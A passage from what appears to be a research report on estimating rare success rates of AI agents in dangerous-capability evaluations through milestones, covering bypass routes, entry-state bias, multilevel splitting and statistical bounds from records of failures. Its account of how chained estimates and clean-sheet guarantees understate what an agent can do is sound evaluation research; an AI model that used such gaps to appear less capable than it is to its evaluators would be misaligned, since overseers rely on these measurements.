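Evaluators often take their milestones from a successful run, because it shows that the task is possible and what a solution looks like. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) automates this. An agent solves a task with live online tools, and a language model turns the record of the run into a list of effects that a correct solution should produce. Different tools can have the same effect, so a milestone may accept more than one. Of 4,651 milestones that require a tool's effect, 15.5% accept two or more tools, and one accepts twelve. Milestones have a fixed order only where one effect depends on another.

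Kamiński and colleagues then test each task's milestones against the run they came from and discard the task if that run fails, which removes roughly a quarter of the tasks. This test catches milestones that the model invented, but any real step in the original run will pass, even if every other agent could avoid it. Kamiński and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They also checked 100 tasks by hand and found that 98.9% of the milestones matched something in the original run, and that all of those were necessary to that run. This leaves open whether another route could do without them.

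Human reviewers looked at all 750 results for one model and agreed with about 95% of the passes, but with only 74% of the verdicts overall. Most of the disagreements were therefore over runs that the automatic scorer had failed, which suggests that it errs mainly by failing successful runs. This may be partly because the scorer replays recorded responses from the tools. If an agent makes a call unlike any in the original run, it receives an error, so it cannot succeed by a completely new route. Kamiński and colleagues accept this in order to give every model the same conditions, and treat their scores as lower bounds. An argument that a model is unable to do a task needs an upper bound on its success.

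Several solutions are better than one if the evaluator uses them to rule out milestones that any solution skips. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model for six plans and keeps the milestones that appear in a majority of the valid ones. If all six are valid, a milestone needs to appear in only four, so it can be kept even though two plans reach the goal without it. One such plan is enough to show that the milestone is avoidable. The plans also come from the same model, which may miss the same routes each time.

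When Shi and colleagues compared their milestones with the ones that experts wrote for ToolSandbox, 84% of the tool operations matched, and the milestones covered 82% of the experts' operations. This is good agreement, but the experts' milestones include actions such as the contact search, so matching them doesn't show that every solution must pass through a milestone.

Shi and colleagues also use milestones to save computing time. If an agent goes 16 observations without progress towards the next milestone, they treat it as stuck and end the evaluation. This may be sensible for comparing models, which is their purpose, but it would be a mistake in a search for bypasses, because an agent on an unlisted route looks the same as one making no progress. An evaluator looking for bypasses should let at least some runs continue to the end.

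### Frequent states and necessary states

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, has its own methods for finding bottlenecks from records of past runs. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes bottlenecks as small regions that a learner must pass through to reach a larger one. Examples are a doorway between two rooms and a key that unlocks further levels of a video game. A program that has learned to reach a bottleneck can reuse that skill whenever it needs to get to the other side.

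An early method compares successful runs with failed ones. It gives each state s a score called its diverse density:

DD(s) = [product of P(s) over successful runs] × [product of 1 − P(s) over failed runs]

P(s) is the fraction of a run's steps that the learner spent in s. If any successful run never visited s, one factor is zero, and so is the score. A state with a positive score therefore lies on every successful route in the record. The evaluator looks for the same property when she compares known routes, and the score has the same limitation as her comparison, because a route that no recorded run took cannot lower it. If all 20 successful runs on record passed through a state, as many as 14% of the agent's successes could still avoid it, at 95% confidence.

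Other methods turn the record into a map, with a point for each state and a line for each move the learner made between states. One looks for a minimum cut, the set of lines with the lowest total transition probability whose removal separates the start from the goal. Every route on the map crosses at least one of these lines. If the lines lead to several states, those states together form a disjunctive milestone, although the learner may be able to avoid any single one.

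Another measure, betweenness centrality, is based on how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. A state can score highly on this measure without being necessary. In a standard test, four rooms form a square, with a doorway between each pair of neighbouring rooms. The doorways score highly because all movement between rooms goes through them. But a learner can reach the diagonally opposite room by going either way round, so no single doorway is necessary for that journey.

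In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) also object that a method based on visits can pick out states that have little effect on success, because a learner that makes a wrong move there can turn back. They look instead for critical states, where the expected reward depends most on the next action. They test this in a maze of 121 cells with a cliff down the middle column, except for one gap. The gap receives the highest score, because a step up or down from it ends the run in failure.

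The gap is also a bottleneck, but critical and necessary states can differ, even in this maze. Every route passes through the cell just before the gap, yet no single step from that cell leads over the cliff, so the cell is necessary but not critical. If there were a second gap, both gaps would be critical but neither would be necessary, because the learner could use the other. An evaluator can use visit counts to find candidate milestones, and can use critical states to see where agents are likely to fail. To find out whether a state is necessary, she still has to look for a route around it.

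These methods are also difficult to apply to AI agents. Klissarov and colleagues note that most of them need an explicit map of separate states and struggle when there are too many to list. A maze has few enough states that a learner often revisits them. Two runs on a real computer almost never produce identical files and logs, so the evaluator has to decide which differences to ignore before judging whether both runs reached the same state.

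### Blocking the state

The blocking test applies the planners' removal test to real agents. For the wallet task, the evaluator could block sites that offer wallet software and check whether any agent still obtains a working address. If one does, the download is avoidable.

Blocking a state is harder than blocking an action, because the agent may reach the state in a way the evaluator did not foresee. The environment can undo the state whenever it occurs. In the earlier example of the protected file, the test system could cancel any employee's password as soon as the agent obtained it. The evaluator then has to check the records to confirm that no agent used a password before the system cancelled it.

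A block can also be too broad. If she prevents the download by disconnecting the machine from the internet, she also closes the route through an exchange. Agents that would have taken that route now fail, and the download looks more necessary than it is. The block should remove the milestone state and change nothing else.

If no agent gets round the block, the result is much less informative, especially when the agent rarely succeeds anyway. Suppose that a third of the successes of the agent that succeeds once in 400 runs bypass the milestone. Such successes occur once in 1,200 runs, so a hundred blocked runs will probably contain none. The evaluator is more likely to find a bypass if she uses a more capable agent, allows more time, or tells the agent that the usual route is blocked. She can also ask people to try. Lu and colleagues had one expert write each ToolSandbox task while another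 played the agent to check the milestones. A person in that role is more likely to find a different solution if they have not seen the planned one.

A success with the block in place shows that a route around the milestone exists, but not how often the original agent would take it. For example, an agent may write its own key-generation code only after it fails to download a wallet. To learn how common the bypass is, the evaluator needs complete runs without the block.

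### Saving the states that agents reach

Once a milestone has passed these checks, the evaluator needs states from which to start the next stage. A milestone describes only part of the situation, so she also has to save the files, running programs, open accounts, and the agent's record of what it has done and learned.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) uses milestones to collect training examples of long computer tasks. Each milestone pairs a subtask with a check on its observable result. When an agent passes the check, the team saves a copy of its workspace and its notes on completed work, findings and remaining goals. The team can keep several passing states and try different continuations from each. A separate program judges the finished work against the original task's requirements, so passing the milestones does not by itself count as success.

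In one example, agents build a greenhouse café in a 3D modelling program. The milestones are the frame, the interior and solar equipment, and the final image. Some branches complete part of the later work early, so two agents can pass the same check with different amounts left to do. Saving only the tidiest result would hide this variation.

How hard it is to save states depends on how much exists outside the agent. Ma and colleagues added saving and replay to one agent framework with about a thousand lines of code and a few days of an engineer's time. Those agents solved mathematics problems in conversation, so there was no outside environment to save. Live services are harder. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs on live servers, only 33% of the recorded effects came out the same among the calls that completed. In almost all the other cases, the call still worked but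 returned something different. An evaluator who saves an agent's files but not the websites it depends on may therefore restart it in a situation that no agent ever reached.

For a chained estimate, she should also draw saved states at random from all those that pass, as Højmark and colleagues did. The NorthCUA Team choose promising states because they want successful examples, so the share of their continuations that succeed is not an estimate of how often an agent would succeed unaided.

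## What happens to the product when a milestone can be bypassed

Every successful run either meets a given milestone M on its way to the goal or never meets it. The end-to-end success rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

P(success) = P(M) × P(success | M) + P(success without M)

P(success without M) is the probability that a run reaches the goal without meeting milestone M. It equals the share of runs that never meet M multiplied by the success rate among those runs. A chained estimate with one milestone includes only P(M) × P(success | M). If the evaluator measures both stages correctly, this estimate is a lower bound that falls short of the true success rate by P(success without M). It equals the true rate only if the agent never succeeds by bypassing M.

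### How much the estimate leaves out

Suppose an agent meets the milestone in 10% of runs and succeeds in 20% of those, but also succeeds in 3% of the runs that never meet it. The chained estimate is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020. The bypasses add 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.027, so the true success rate is 0.047. The table compares this with a harder task.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that meet the milestone | 10% | 1% |
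| Success rate after the milestone | 20% | 5% |
| Success rate in the other runs | 3% | 0.5% |
| Chained estimate | 0.020 | 0.0005 |
| Rate of bypasses | 0.027 | about 0.0050 |
| True success rate | 0.047 | about 0.0055 |

In the harder task, the true rate is almost 11 times the chained estimate, compared with 2.4 times in the easier one. The side route also became harder, but its success rate fell only sixfold, while the planned route's fell fortyfold. So bypasses make up 91% of the agent's successes, up from 57%. If bypasses make up a share b of successes, the true rate is 1/(1 − b) times the chained estimate.

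A very low chained estimate is therefore weak evidence that the true success rate is very low. It shows that the planned route is hard for the agent, which is usually why the evaluator needed milestones, but it gives no information about other routes. To conclude that the agent succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, the evaluator also needs evidence that bypasses occur less than 0.1% of the time.

The same problem can make a safety measure look better than it is. Suppose the developer changes the agent so that it never meets the milestone in the harder task, and the runs that would have met it now succeed as often as the runs that already missed it. The chained estimate falls to zero, while the true success rate falls only from 0.55% to 0.5%.

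With several milestones, the product counts only the runs that meet all of them in order. Suppose there are five milestones, and 10% of successful runs miss each one. If the same runs miss all five, the estimate is 10% too low. If the misses are independent, it is 41% too low, and if no run misses more than one, it is 50% too low. Since most of the reduction in variance comes from the first milestone, an evaluator who is unsure whether her milestones can be bypassed has good reason to use only one or two.

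### Why a true bottleneck is not enough

Now suppose that every successful attack requires working credentials, so that "holds credentials" is a bottleneck state. Of the agents that reach it, 90% hold an ordinary user account and go on to succeed with probability 0.1. The other 10% hold an administrator account and succeed with probability 0.8. The correct rate for the second stage is:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

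The two groups differ in their entry state, the full situation in which an agent begins a stage, including everything the milestone does not specify. An evaluator who prepares an administrator account measures a success rate of 0.8, almost five times the true rate, and her chained estimate is no longer a lower bound. If she prepares a user account, she measures 0.1, about 40% below the true rate. Most agents have a user account, but nearly half of the successes come from the few with an administrator account.

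She can avoid both errors by drawing her starting states at random from the agent's own successes. Each kind of account then appears as often as the agent obtains it, so the measured rate is 0.17 on average, even if she doesn't know that the type of account matters.

The evaluator has to repeat this at every milestone because the mix of agents changes. Suppose the agent must first find a file and then copy it out, and that each step succeeds at the same rates as before, 0.8 for administrators and 0.1 for the others. Administrators make up 10% of the agents that start looking for the file but 47% of those that find it. The success rate from credentials to the end is 0.073. If the evaluator used the original mix for both steps, she would get 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.029.

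*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) deals with the same shift. It compares predictions made at different points in a run, and runs that end early drop out of the later comparisons. To separate the effect of better information from the effect of the changing group, it follows a fixed set of runs that last at least ten turns. An evaluator making a chained estimate instead needs the group to change as it does in the agent's complete runs.

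Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example. A hidden condition holds in a fraction r of campaigns, and every attempt in a campaign succeeds if the condition holds and fails if it doesn't. Each of two milestones has a success rate of r when tested from a fresh start, so the product is r². But a campaign that passes the first milestone always passes the second, so the true rate is r. If r is 1%, the product is a hundred times too low. The researchers therefore assume in their calculations that the success rate measured from a prepared state is at least as high as the rate after any history that can occur in deployment. They call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it.

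### What an agent carries over from earlier stages

Some parts of an entry state are harder to notice than the account type. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) define the state from which an agent continues as the combination of the task, the condition of the environment, the visible history and the number of actions left. A language model reads its own history before each action, so two agents with identical files and accounts can still have different chances of success if their histories differ.

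In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors in a model's earlier answers affect its later accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Models that answered without reasoning first were much more accurate at turn 100 when the history was free of errors. Larger models were less affected by the length of the history but remained sensitive to the errors in it.

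A human-written solution gives the agent a history free of its own mistakes, so for such models it probably makes the next stage easier than in a complete run. The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The strongest current agents also reason before they act, so a clean history may help them less.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how long a single wrong detail can last. Qwen3-8B, a small model without reasoning, numbered each record in a series as it processed them. At around step 100, Serval raised the number in one of the model's past answers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the exact count came before each later message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs. A milestone such as "has processed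 100 records" is met whether or not the count is right.

Text that the evaluator adds can also affect performance. In the same task, the model made no counting errors when it saw only the records, but it made them in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text preceded each record. An evaluator who starts a stage with her own summary of the agent's progress may help the agent or distract it. Continuing from the agent's saved history avoids both effects.

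### When the agent rarely passes the first stage

A small sample of the agent's own successes can easily miss an important kind of entry state. If the evaluator has only five successes, as she might after a hundred first-stage runs at a pass rate of 1 in 20, there is a 59% chance that all five are user accounts. She then measures a second-stage rate of about 0.1 and can't tell from her results that she has missed the administrator accounts. If exactly one of the five is an administrator account, she measures about 0.24. To have a 95% chance of including at least one administrator account, she needs 29 successes, or about 580 first-stage runs.

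She could borrow starting states from a stronger agent instead, but the result would not describe either agent. Liu and Qian tested such combinations in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They used two versions of a model, one that had learned by imitating examples and one that had learned by reinforcement. One version acted until it was exactly two actions from success, and then each version continued from an identical copy of that state. The success rate of a combination is:

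success rate = share of runs in which the first version reaches such a state × completion rate of the second version from those states

The arrival rate and the completion rate both depend on which version of the agent acts first. The version with reinforcement learning reached these states about six times as often and was also better at finishing from identical states. If an evaluator multiplies a weak agent's arrival rate by its completion rate from a strong agent's states, the two factors come from different distributions of states.

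The same dependence makes it risky to compare the stage rates of two agents. A better agent may reach a milestone on difficult tasks where a worse agent fails earlier, and this can lower the better agent's success rate after the milestone. When Liu and Qian counted every run, the benefit of letting the reinforcement-learning version finish was larger if that version had also started. When they counted only the runs that reached the handoff, the estimated benefit was smaller if that version had also started, though the margin of error was wide.

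### Levels that every run must cross

No run can skip a level in multilevel splitting or subset simulation, two older methods related to the chained estimate. For example, *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2016) assumes that the process changes continuously, as a river's level does when it rises past four and five metres before reaching six.

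Their program starts N simulated paths and makes R copies of each path that reaches a level. Each copy continues at random from the place where the original arrived, and the program copies it again if it reaches the next level. With M intermediate levels, the estimate is:

estimated probability = number of copies that reach the rare event / (N × Rᴹ)

Some places on a level may offer a better chance of success than others, just as an administrator account does. These differences add variance to the estimate but do not bias it, because every copy continues from a place that a path reached. The added variance depends on how much the chance of later success varies across the level, and it is zero only if that chance is the same everywhere.

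In the credentials example, suppose the evaluator makes 100 first-stage runs, of which 1 in 20 passes on average, and continues each success 20 times. Lagnoux and Lezaud's formula gives a variance of 0.53, relative to the square of the true success rate. If every account had the average success rate of 0.17, the variance would be 0.24. A hundred whole runs, which take roughly as much computing, have a variance of 1.17. The uneven accounts therefore reduce the milestone's advantage over whole runs from a factor of about five to about two. Even continuing each success an unlimited number of times would lower the variance only to about 0.50, because all the copies would start from the same few accounts.

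In subset simulation, engineers track a structure's margin of safety, which reaches zero when the structure fails. The program sets a series of smaller and smaller margins, called levels, typically so that 10% to 30% of samples pass each one. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) reports fairly accurate estimates for a probability of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below what ordinary sampling can measure. Højmark and colleagues note that the milestone method differs mainly in where each stage starts. Subset simulation generates new starting points by randomly changing earlier samples that passed the level.

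### Missing a route even when the levels are sound

No failure can skip a level in subset simulation, but the simulation can still miss a route to failure. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, study an example in which a system fails if one random quantity exceeds 4 standard deviations or another exceeds 5. More than 99% of failures happen in the first way. Near the starting point, though, the safety margin shrinks much faster as the second quantity grows than as the first does. Most samples that pass the early levels are therefore heading toward the rarer kind of failure, and the common kind drops out of the simulation.

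Kanjilal and Bect repeated the simulation 10,000 times with 500 samples per level. Most estimates were far too low, but a few very high ones raised the average to 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, close to the reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. The typical error was a factor of about 80.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern for a simulated particle that can travel between two resting places by an upper or a lower channel. The paper proves that its version of splitting gives the correct probability on average for any measure of progress. With progress measured by horizontal position, 98% of the repetitions with any successful path had successes only in the lower channel. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had them only in the upper channel, but these contributed about three quarters of the overall average. A typical repetition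 gave about a third of the correct probability. With progress measured by distance from the start, about half of the repetitions used each channel, and the results were much more stable.

An evaluator usually produces one estimate, so if most single estimates are too low, hers will probably be too low even if the method is right on average. Bréhier and colleagues recommend comparing the results from different measures of progress, and the evaluator could likewise compare estimates from two different sets of milestones. If she has measured the stages correctly, both estimates are lower bounds, so the higher one is closer to the truth, apart from sampling error.

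The best measure of progress would be the chance of eventual success from each state, because all states at the same level would then be equally likely to lead to success. But at the start of a run, this chance is the probability being estimated. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes this point about language models and adds that training a second model to predict the chance is hard because the training data contain so few successes.

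Chemists who simulate large molecules have found two ways to deal with uneven entry states, in a method they call milestoning. Their milestones are surfaces that a molecule crosses as it changes shape. The original method records which surface the molecule reached last and ignores where on the surface it arrived. Lin, Lu and Vanden-Eijnden (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Optimal Milestoning (with a Detour via Exact Milestoning)*, prove that this still gives exact average travel times if each surface is chosen so that the probability that the molecule came from the starting region rather than the end region is the same at every point on it.

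The alternative, called exact milestoning, keeps the position at which the molecule arrives. The choice of surfaces is then formally arbitrary, as *A mathematical framework for exact milestoning* (2015) observes, although a good choice saves computing time. Evaluators of AI agents can seldom find milestones with equally promising entry states, so the second approach, saving the states that agents actually reach, is more practical for them. They still cannot choose milestones as freely, because an agent, unlike a molecule at a closed surface, can bypass a milestone.

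### Coverage and uniformity

A disjunctive milestone removes bypasses by accepting several states, but those states may leave the agent with very different amounts of work. In the earlier example of the protected file, an agent could obtain an employee's credentials or an encrypted backup copy. Suppose it obtains credentials in 4% of runs and then reads the file half the time. In another 16% of runs it obtains the backup copy, and then succeeds 5% of the time. No run obtains both, and no other route works. The true success rate is:

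0.04 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.028

If the milestone is "holds credentials", the chained estimate is 0.020, which is 29% too low. If the milestone is "holds credentials or the backup copy", the agent reaches it in 20% of runs and then succeeds 14% of the time on average, which gives the correct estimate of 0.028.

This works only if the second stage starts from the right mix of states. If the evaluator prepares only one starting state, with credentials, she gets 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, more than three times the true rate. If that one state has a backup copy instead, she gets 0.010, which is less accurate than the estimate from the narrower milestone. So an evaluator who relies on one human solution can lose accuracy by making her milestone more inclusive.

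If she samples from the agent's own entry states, the broader milestone is usually better, despite the extra variance. This is less clear when the agent passes so rarely that she has only a handful of states to sample from. She may then prefer to treat the two kinds of state separately.

### Adding the bypasses back

The evaluator can also keep a milestone that some solutions bypass and measure the successes that the product leaves out. She lets every first-stage run that has not met the milestone continue until the time limit for the whole task, and checks whether it reaches the goal. The share of first-stage runs that succeed without meeting the milestone estimates the bypass rate, which she adds to the product.

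This has the same effect as changing the milestone to "holds credentials, or has already reached the goal". Every successful run meets this milestone, whatever route it takes, so she doesn't need a list of routes. In the easier task from the table, 12.7% of runs meet the new milestone and about 37% of those succeed, so the product is 0.047, which is correct.

The drawback is that she finds bypasses only as often as they occur in whole runs. In the easier task, a hundred first-stage runs have a 94% chance of containing at least one bypass. In the harder task the chance is 39%, and seeing no bypasses in a hundred runs would not show that the bypass rate is below 0.1%.

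The corrected estimate also loses much of the advantage of using milestones. For the easier task, its variance with a hundred trials at each stage is about a third lower than that of a hundred whole runs, and for the harder task it is only 9% lower. When most successes are bypasses, measuring the planned route precisely does little to improve the estimate of total success. Letting the first-stage runs continue also takes more computing.

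An evaluator who needs an upper limit on the success rate can use the blocking test. If the block removes only the milestone state, runs that would have avoided the milestone are unchanged, while some of the others may find a second route. The success rate with the block in place is therefore at least as high as the rate at which runs normally succeed by bypassing the milestone. Adding this blocked success rate to a correctly measured chained estimate gives at least the true success rate, apart from sampling error. The evaluator still has to measure the blocked success rate, which may itself be very small.

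### Adding up the routes

If the evaluator knows the main routes, she can estimate each one separately. For the protected file, she would measure how often the agent obtains credentials and how often it then succeeds, and multiply the two rates. She would do the same for the backup copy and add the results. She can then test the backup route many times even if the agent seldom takes it. The entry states within each route are also more alike, so a small sample is less likely to mislead her. Shi and colleagues observe that existing evaluators of agent runs mostly rely on a single reference path, so she may have to collect the other routes herself.

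She has to avoid counting a run twice when it belongs to more than one route. Suppose 2.0% of all runs succeed after obtaining credentials, 1.2% succeed after obtaining the backup copy, and both figures include the 0.4% that succeed after obtaining both. Adding the two figures gives 3.2%, but the true rate is 2.8%. To avoid the double counting, she can assign each run to whichever state it reached first and start the second stage from that moment. If she cannot separate the routes, the sum is an upper bound on the success rate through the routes she has listed.

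Kanjilal and Bect repair subset simulation in a similar way. They divide all possible inputs into non-overlapping regions, give each region its own series of levels, and add up the results. In their example with two kinds of failure, this cut the typical error from a factor of about 80 to about 3, with only 6% more computing. There was no improvement when the regions were chosen so that the main kind of failure shared a region with half of the rarer kind.

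Separating the routes when it isn't needed makes the estimates less accurate. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, tried ordinary subset simulation on a problem with four equally likely kinds of failure. It found all four in only 9 of 50 runs, and he expected this to make the estimates too low. Kanjilal and Bect tested a problem of the same form 10,000 times and found that the estimates were not too low, because the failures that a run found made up for the ones it missed. Dividing the inputs into four regions made the estimates slightly less accurate, and using eight reduced accuracy further, since each region received fewer samples. An evaluator should therefore separate routes that differ in how likely they are to succeed, and can leave similar ones together.

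Their regions cover every possible input, so the program can estimate the most that the unfinished regions could still add. It stops when that amount is at most 0.1% of the total. A list of attack routes isn't guaranteed to be complete, and the sum leaves out any route the evaluator hasn't thought of. She can combine the two repairs by adding up the known routes and using complete runs to look for successes by other routes.

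### Returning to whole runs

Sometimes it is better to drop the milestones and measure success on whole runs. In the easier task, a hundred whole runs produce about five successes on average, counting successes by any route. The resulting estimate is imprecise, but it averages the true 4.7%, while the chained estimate averages 2.0%. The harder task takes about 180 whole runs per success, which may still be practical if each run is short.

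At much lower rates, the evaluator could use the weighted ensemble method or the adaptive splitting of Bréhier and colleagues. Both include successes by any route, as long as reaching the goal is scored as full progress. They still need enough runs to find the rare routes.

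## What a record of failures alone can certify

When an agent fails every test at every milestone, the evaluator still has evidence that each stage's success rate is low. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a clean sheet and work out what it can guarantee. Each test is a single attempt at one stage, but someone misusing a model can keep trying, so the researchers look for an upper limit on the probability that the agent completes the task at least once in a campaign of many attempts. They find that forty failed tests can show this probability to be below 1% for a campaign of 169 attempts, but only if the agent loses all its progress whenever it fails and cannot bypass the milestones.

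### A campaign of attempts

In the model, a task has k milestones that the agent must pass in order. The agent attempts one milestone at a time, and how much progress it loses when it fails depends on the task. Under full reset, the agent goes back to the beginning, as an intruder might if every failed step led the company to lock him out and change its passwords. Under full retention, the agent keeps the milestones it has passed and can retry the one it failed. The model also allows for checkpoints, where an agent that fails loses only its progress since the last checkpoint.

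An attempt here means one try at one milestone. Under full reset, an agent that passes two milestones and fails at the third has used three attempts.

An agent's chance of completing a task depends heavily on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose there are four milestones, the agent passes each of them 1% of the time, and it has 100 attempts. Under full reset, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of completing the task is about one in a million. Under full retention, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is 1.8%.

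### Three conditions

The researchers' limits hold under three conditions:

1. The agent moves only from one milestone to the next. It cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and after a failure it keeps no more progress than the reset rule allows.
2. Every attempt counts toward the length of the campaign, although the agent may stop early.
3. Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than its true success rate in the evaluator's tests of that milestone.

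Within these conditions, the agent may remember earlier attempts, change its approach or take advice from a user.

A record of failures alone is no evidence for the first condition, that every milestone is a bottleneck state. Each test starts the agent on the planned route and records only whether it passes the next milestone. If an agent reached the goal without passing that milestone, the evaluator would still record a failure.

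The cap on success rates is the transport assumption from the previous section. It can fail if the agent learns from its mistakes during the campaign, or if its user gives it more resources than the evaluator did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes its measured capability. Success rates from tests with a tight limit may therefore be too low for a campaign without one.

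### Counting the ways to finish

Under full reset, the three conditions give a simple bound:

P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

B is the number of attempts in the campaign, k is the number of milestones, and p₁ to pₖ are the success rates at each milestone when the agent starts from a prepared state. To complete the task, the agent needs k successes in a row, one at each milestone. It can therefore finish on any attempt from k to B, which gives B − k + 1 possibilities. For example, with four milestones and six attempts, it could finish on attempt 4, 5 or 6. The chance of finishing on any particular attempt is at most the product p₁p₂…pₖ, so the chance of finishing within the campaign is at most B − k + 1 times that product.

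Under full retention, the successes don't have to be consecutive, so any k of the B attempts could be the ones that succeed. The multiplier becomes the number of ways to choose k attempts from B. For four milestones and 100 attempts, it rises from 97 to about 3.9 million.

### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to the "Implement paper" task, on which two Gemini models each failed ten tests at all four milestones. They asked how many attempts a campaign could include while keeping the risk of completion at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

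After forty failures, a set of four milestone rates is still plausible if an agent with those rates would fail all forty tests at least 2.5% of the time. Among such sets, the product of the four rates is largest when each rate is 8.8%, which makes it about 1 in 16,600. Multiplied by B − 3, this product stays below 1% for B up to 169.

| What a failure costs | Method | Attempts covered |
|---|---|---|
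| All progress | Simple bound | 169 |
| All progress | Computer-assisted proof | 185 |
| Only the attempt | Exact calculation | 10 |

The simple bound is slightly pessimistic because it allows a run of successes to begin at any attempt, even partway through the task. To get a tighter figure, the researchers used a computer to divide the plausible rates into about 1.3 million small regions and check the worst case in each. This proved that the risk stays within the 1% limit for 185 attempts but can exceed it at 186. The same record covers 166 runs when each run is counted from the beginning of the task to the first failure.

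If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers only ten attempts, and at eleven attempts the risk could reach 1.2%. This is often the more realistic figure for state milestones because many states persist. An agent with working credentials, for example, usually still has them after its next step fails. Full reset fits better when a failure leads defenders to undo the state, such as by cancelling the account. An evaluator who does not know which case applies can use the figure for full retention, which is always at least as cautious.

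Extra tests also help much less when the agent keeps its progress. Doubling the record to twenty failures per milestone raises the number of attempts covered from 169 to 2,427 under full reset, but only from 10 to 19 under full retention. Keeping the original record but lowering the acceptable risk to 0.1% reduces the number to 19 under full reset and 6 under full retention.

The number of milestones has an even larger effect. Suppose an evaluator spreads forty failures evenly across the milestones. Under full reset, the simple bound covers two attempts with two milestones, 169 with four, and about 2.8 million with eight. Some of this gain is real, because shorter stages are easier and an agent that fails all of them must be weak. But each milestone multiplies the limit by another 8.8%, whether or not the agent needs to pass it. Adding milestones that the agent can avoid therefore produces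 a longer but incorrect guarantee from the same number of failures.

Much of the guarantee also depends on the cap on success rates. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, studied a similar problem in the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Some of these systems fail only if all their components fail at once, just as an agent on the planned route succeeds only if it passes every milestone. They found that, without an assumption about whether a component is more likely to fail when another one does, testing the components separately gives no better limit than testing the whole system the same number of times. Without such an assumption, the limit on a single run for the Gemini record would be no better than the 9% from forty whole runs, instead of 1 in 16,600.

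### Adding an allowance for bypasses

An evaluator who cannot rule out bypasses can add their probability to the limit, following the same division of successes as in the previous section:

P(campaign succeeds) ≤ R + b

R is the limit from the clean sheet, and b is the probability that the campaign succeeds by a bypass. If the campaign stopped as soon as the agent left the planned route, R would still limit its chance of success, because the conditions allow an agent to stop at any time. Any success after that point counts toward b, so the campaign's total chance of success is at most R + b.

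If the record of failures limits the risk to 1% and the evaluator can show that bypasses add at most another 1%, the total risk is at most 2%. Either limit could be wrong, so if she has 97.5% confidence in the first and 95% in the second, her confidence in the total may be as low as 92.5%.

### The cost of ruling out bypasses by sampling

An evaluator can put an upper bound on b by running the whole task many times and checking for successes that avoid a milestone. Suppose for now that a campaign is a single complete run. If bypasses occurred in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in n runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The evaluator therefore needs 299 complete runs without a bypass to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the bypass rate is below 1%.

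If all 299 runs fail, however, they show just as directly that the total success rate is below 1%, so the evaluator no longer needs the milestones. If she adds the two limits together, she can conclude only that the total is below 2% with 92.5% confidence. If some runs succeed by the planned route, she can estimate the total success rate from those successes instead. Blocking the milestone does not avoid the problem, because she would still need 299 failed runs with the block in place to reach the same limit.

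A longer campaign requires much more sampling. A bypass that works in 1% of runs has an 81% chance of working at least once in a campaign of 166 runs. To bound the probability of a bypass anywhere in the campaign at 1%, the evaluator would have to observe 299 whole campaigns, or about 50,000 runs.

Milestones reduce the number of tests needed by more when the guarantee must cover more attempts. Suppose an evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the risk of any success in a million attempts is below 0.01%. With four milestones under full reset, about 1,200 tests are enough if all of them fail. Without milestones, she would need about 37 billion failed complete runs. She can rely on the smaller number only if she has some other reason to believe that the agent cannot bypass the milestones.

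The 299 runs must also be representative of how people would use the agent, and the evaluator must count each one separately. Developers often count in other ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results in which OpenAI repeated a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave its model thirty tries at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 tries succeeded. These numbers cannot directly replace n in the calculation above. A published score of 0% supports no limit on the agent's success rate unless the developer also states how many attempts the agent made and how the evaluators chose them.

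The runs must also be independent. If the same missing software package stops the agent in all 299 runs, the evaluator learns little more than she would from one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious limits that account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

### Arguing that no bypass exists

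Milestones save effort only if the argument that they are necessary comes from the task itself, as in the earlier example of having to possess a virus before releasing it. If such an argument is right, it holds for any number of attempts, whereas a bypass that is only rare becomes likely over enough attempts.

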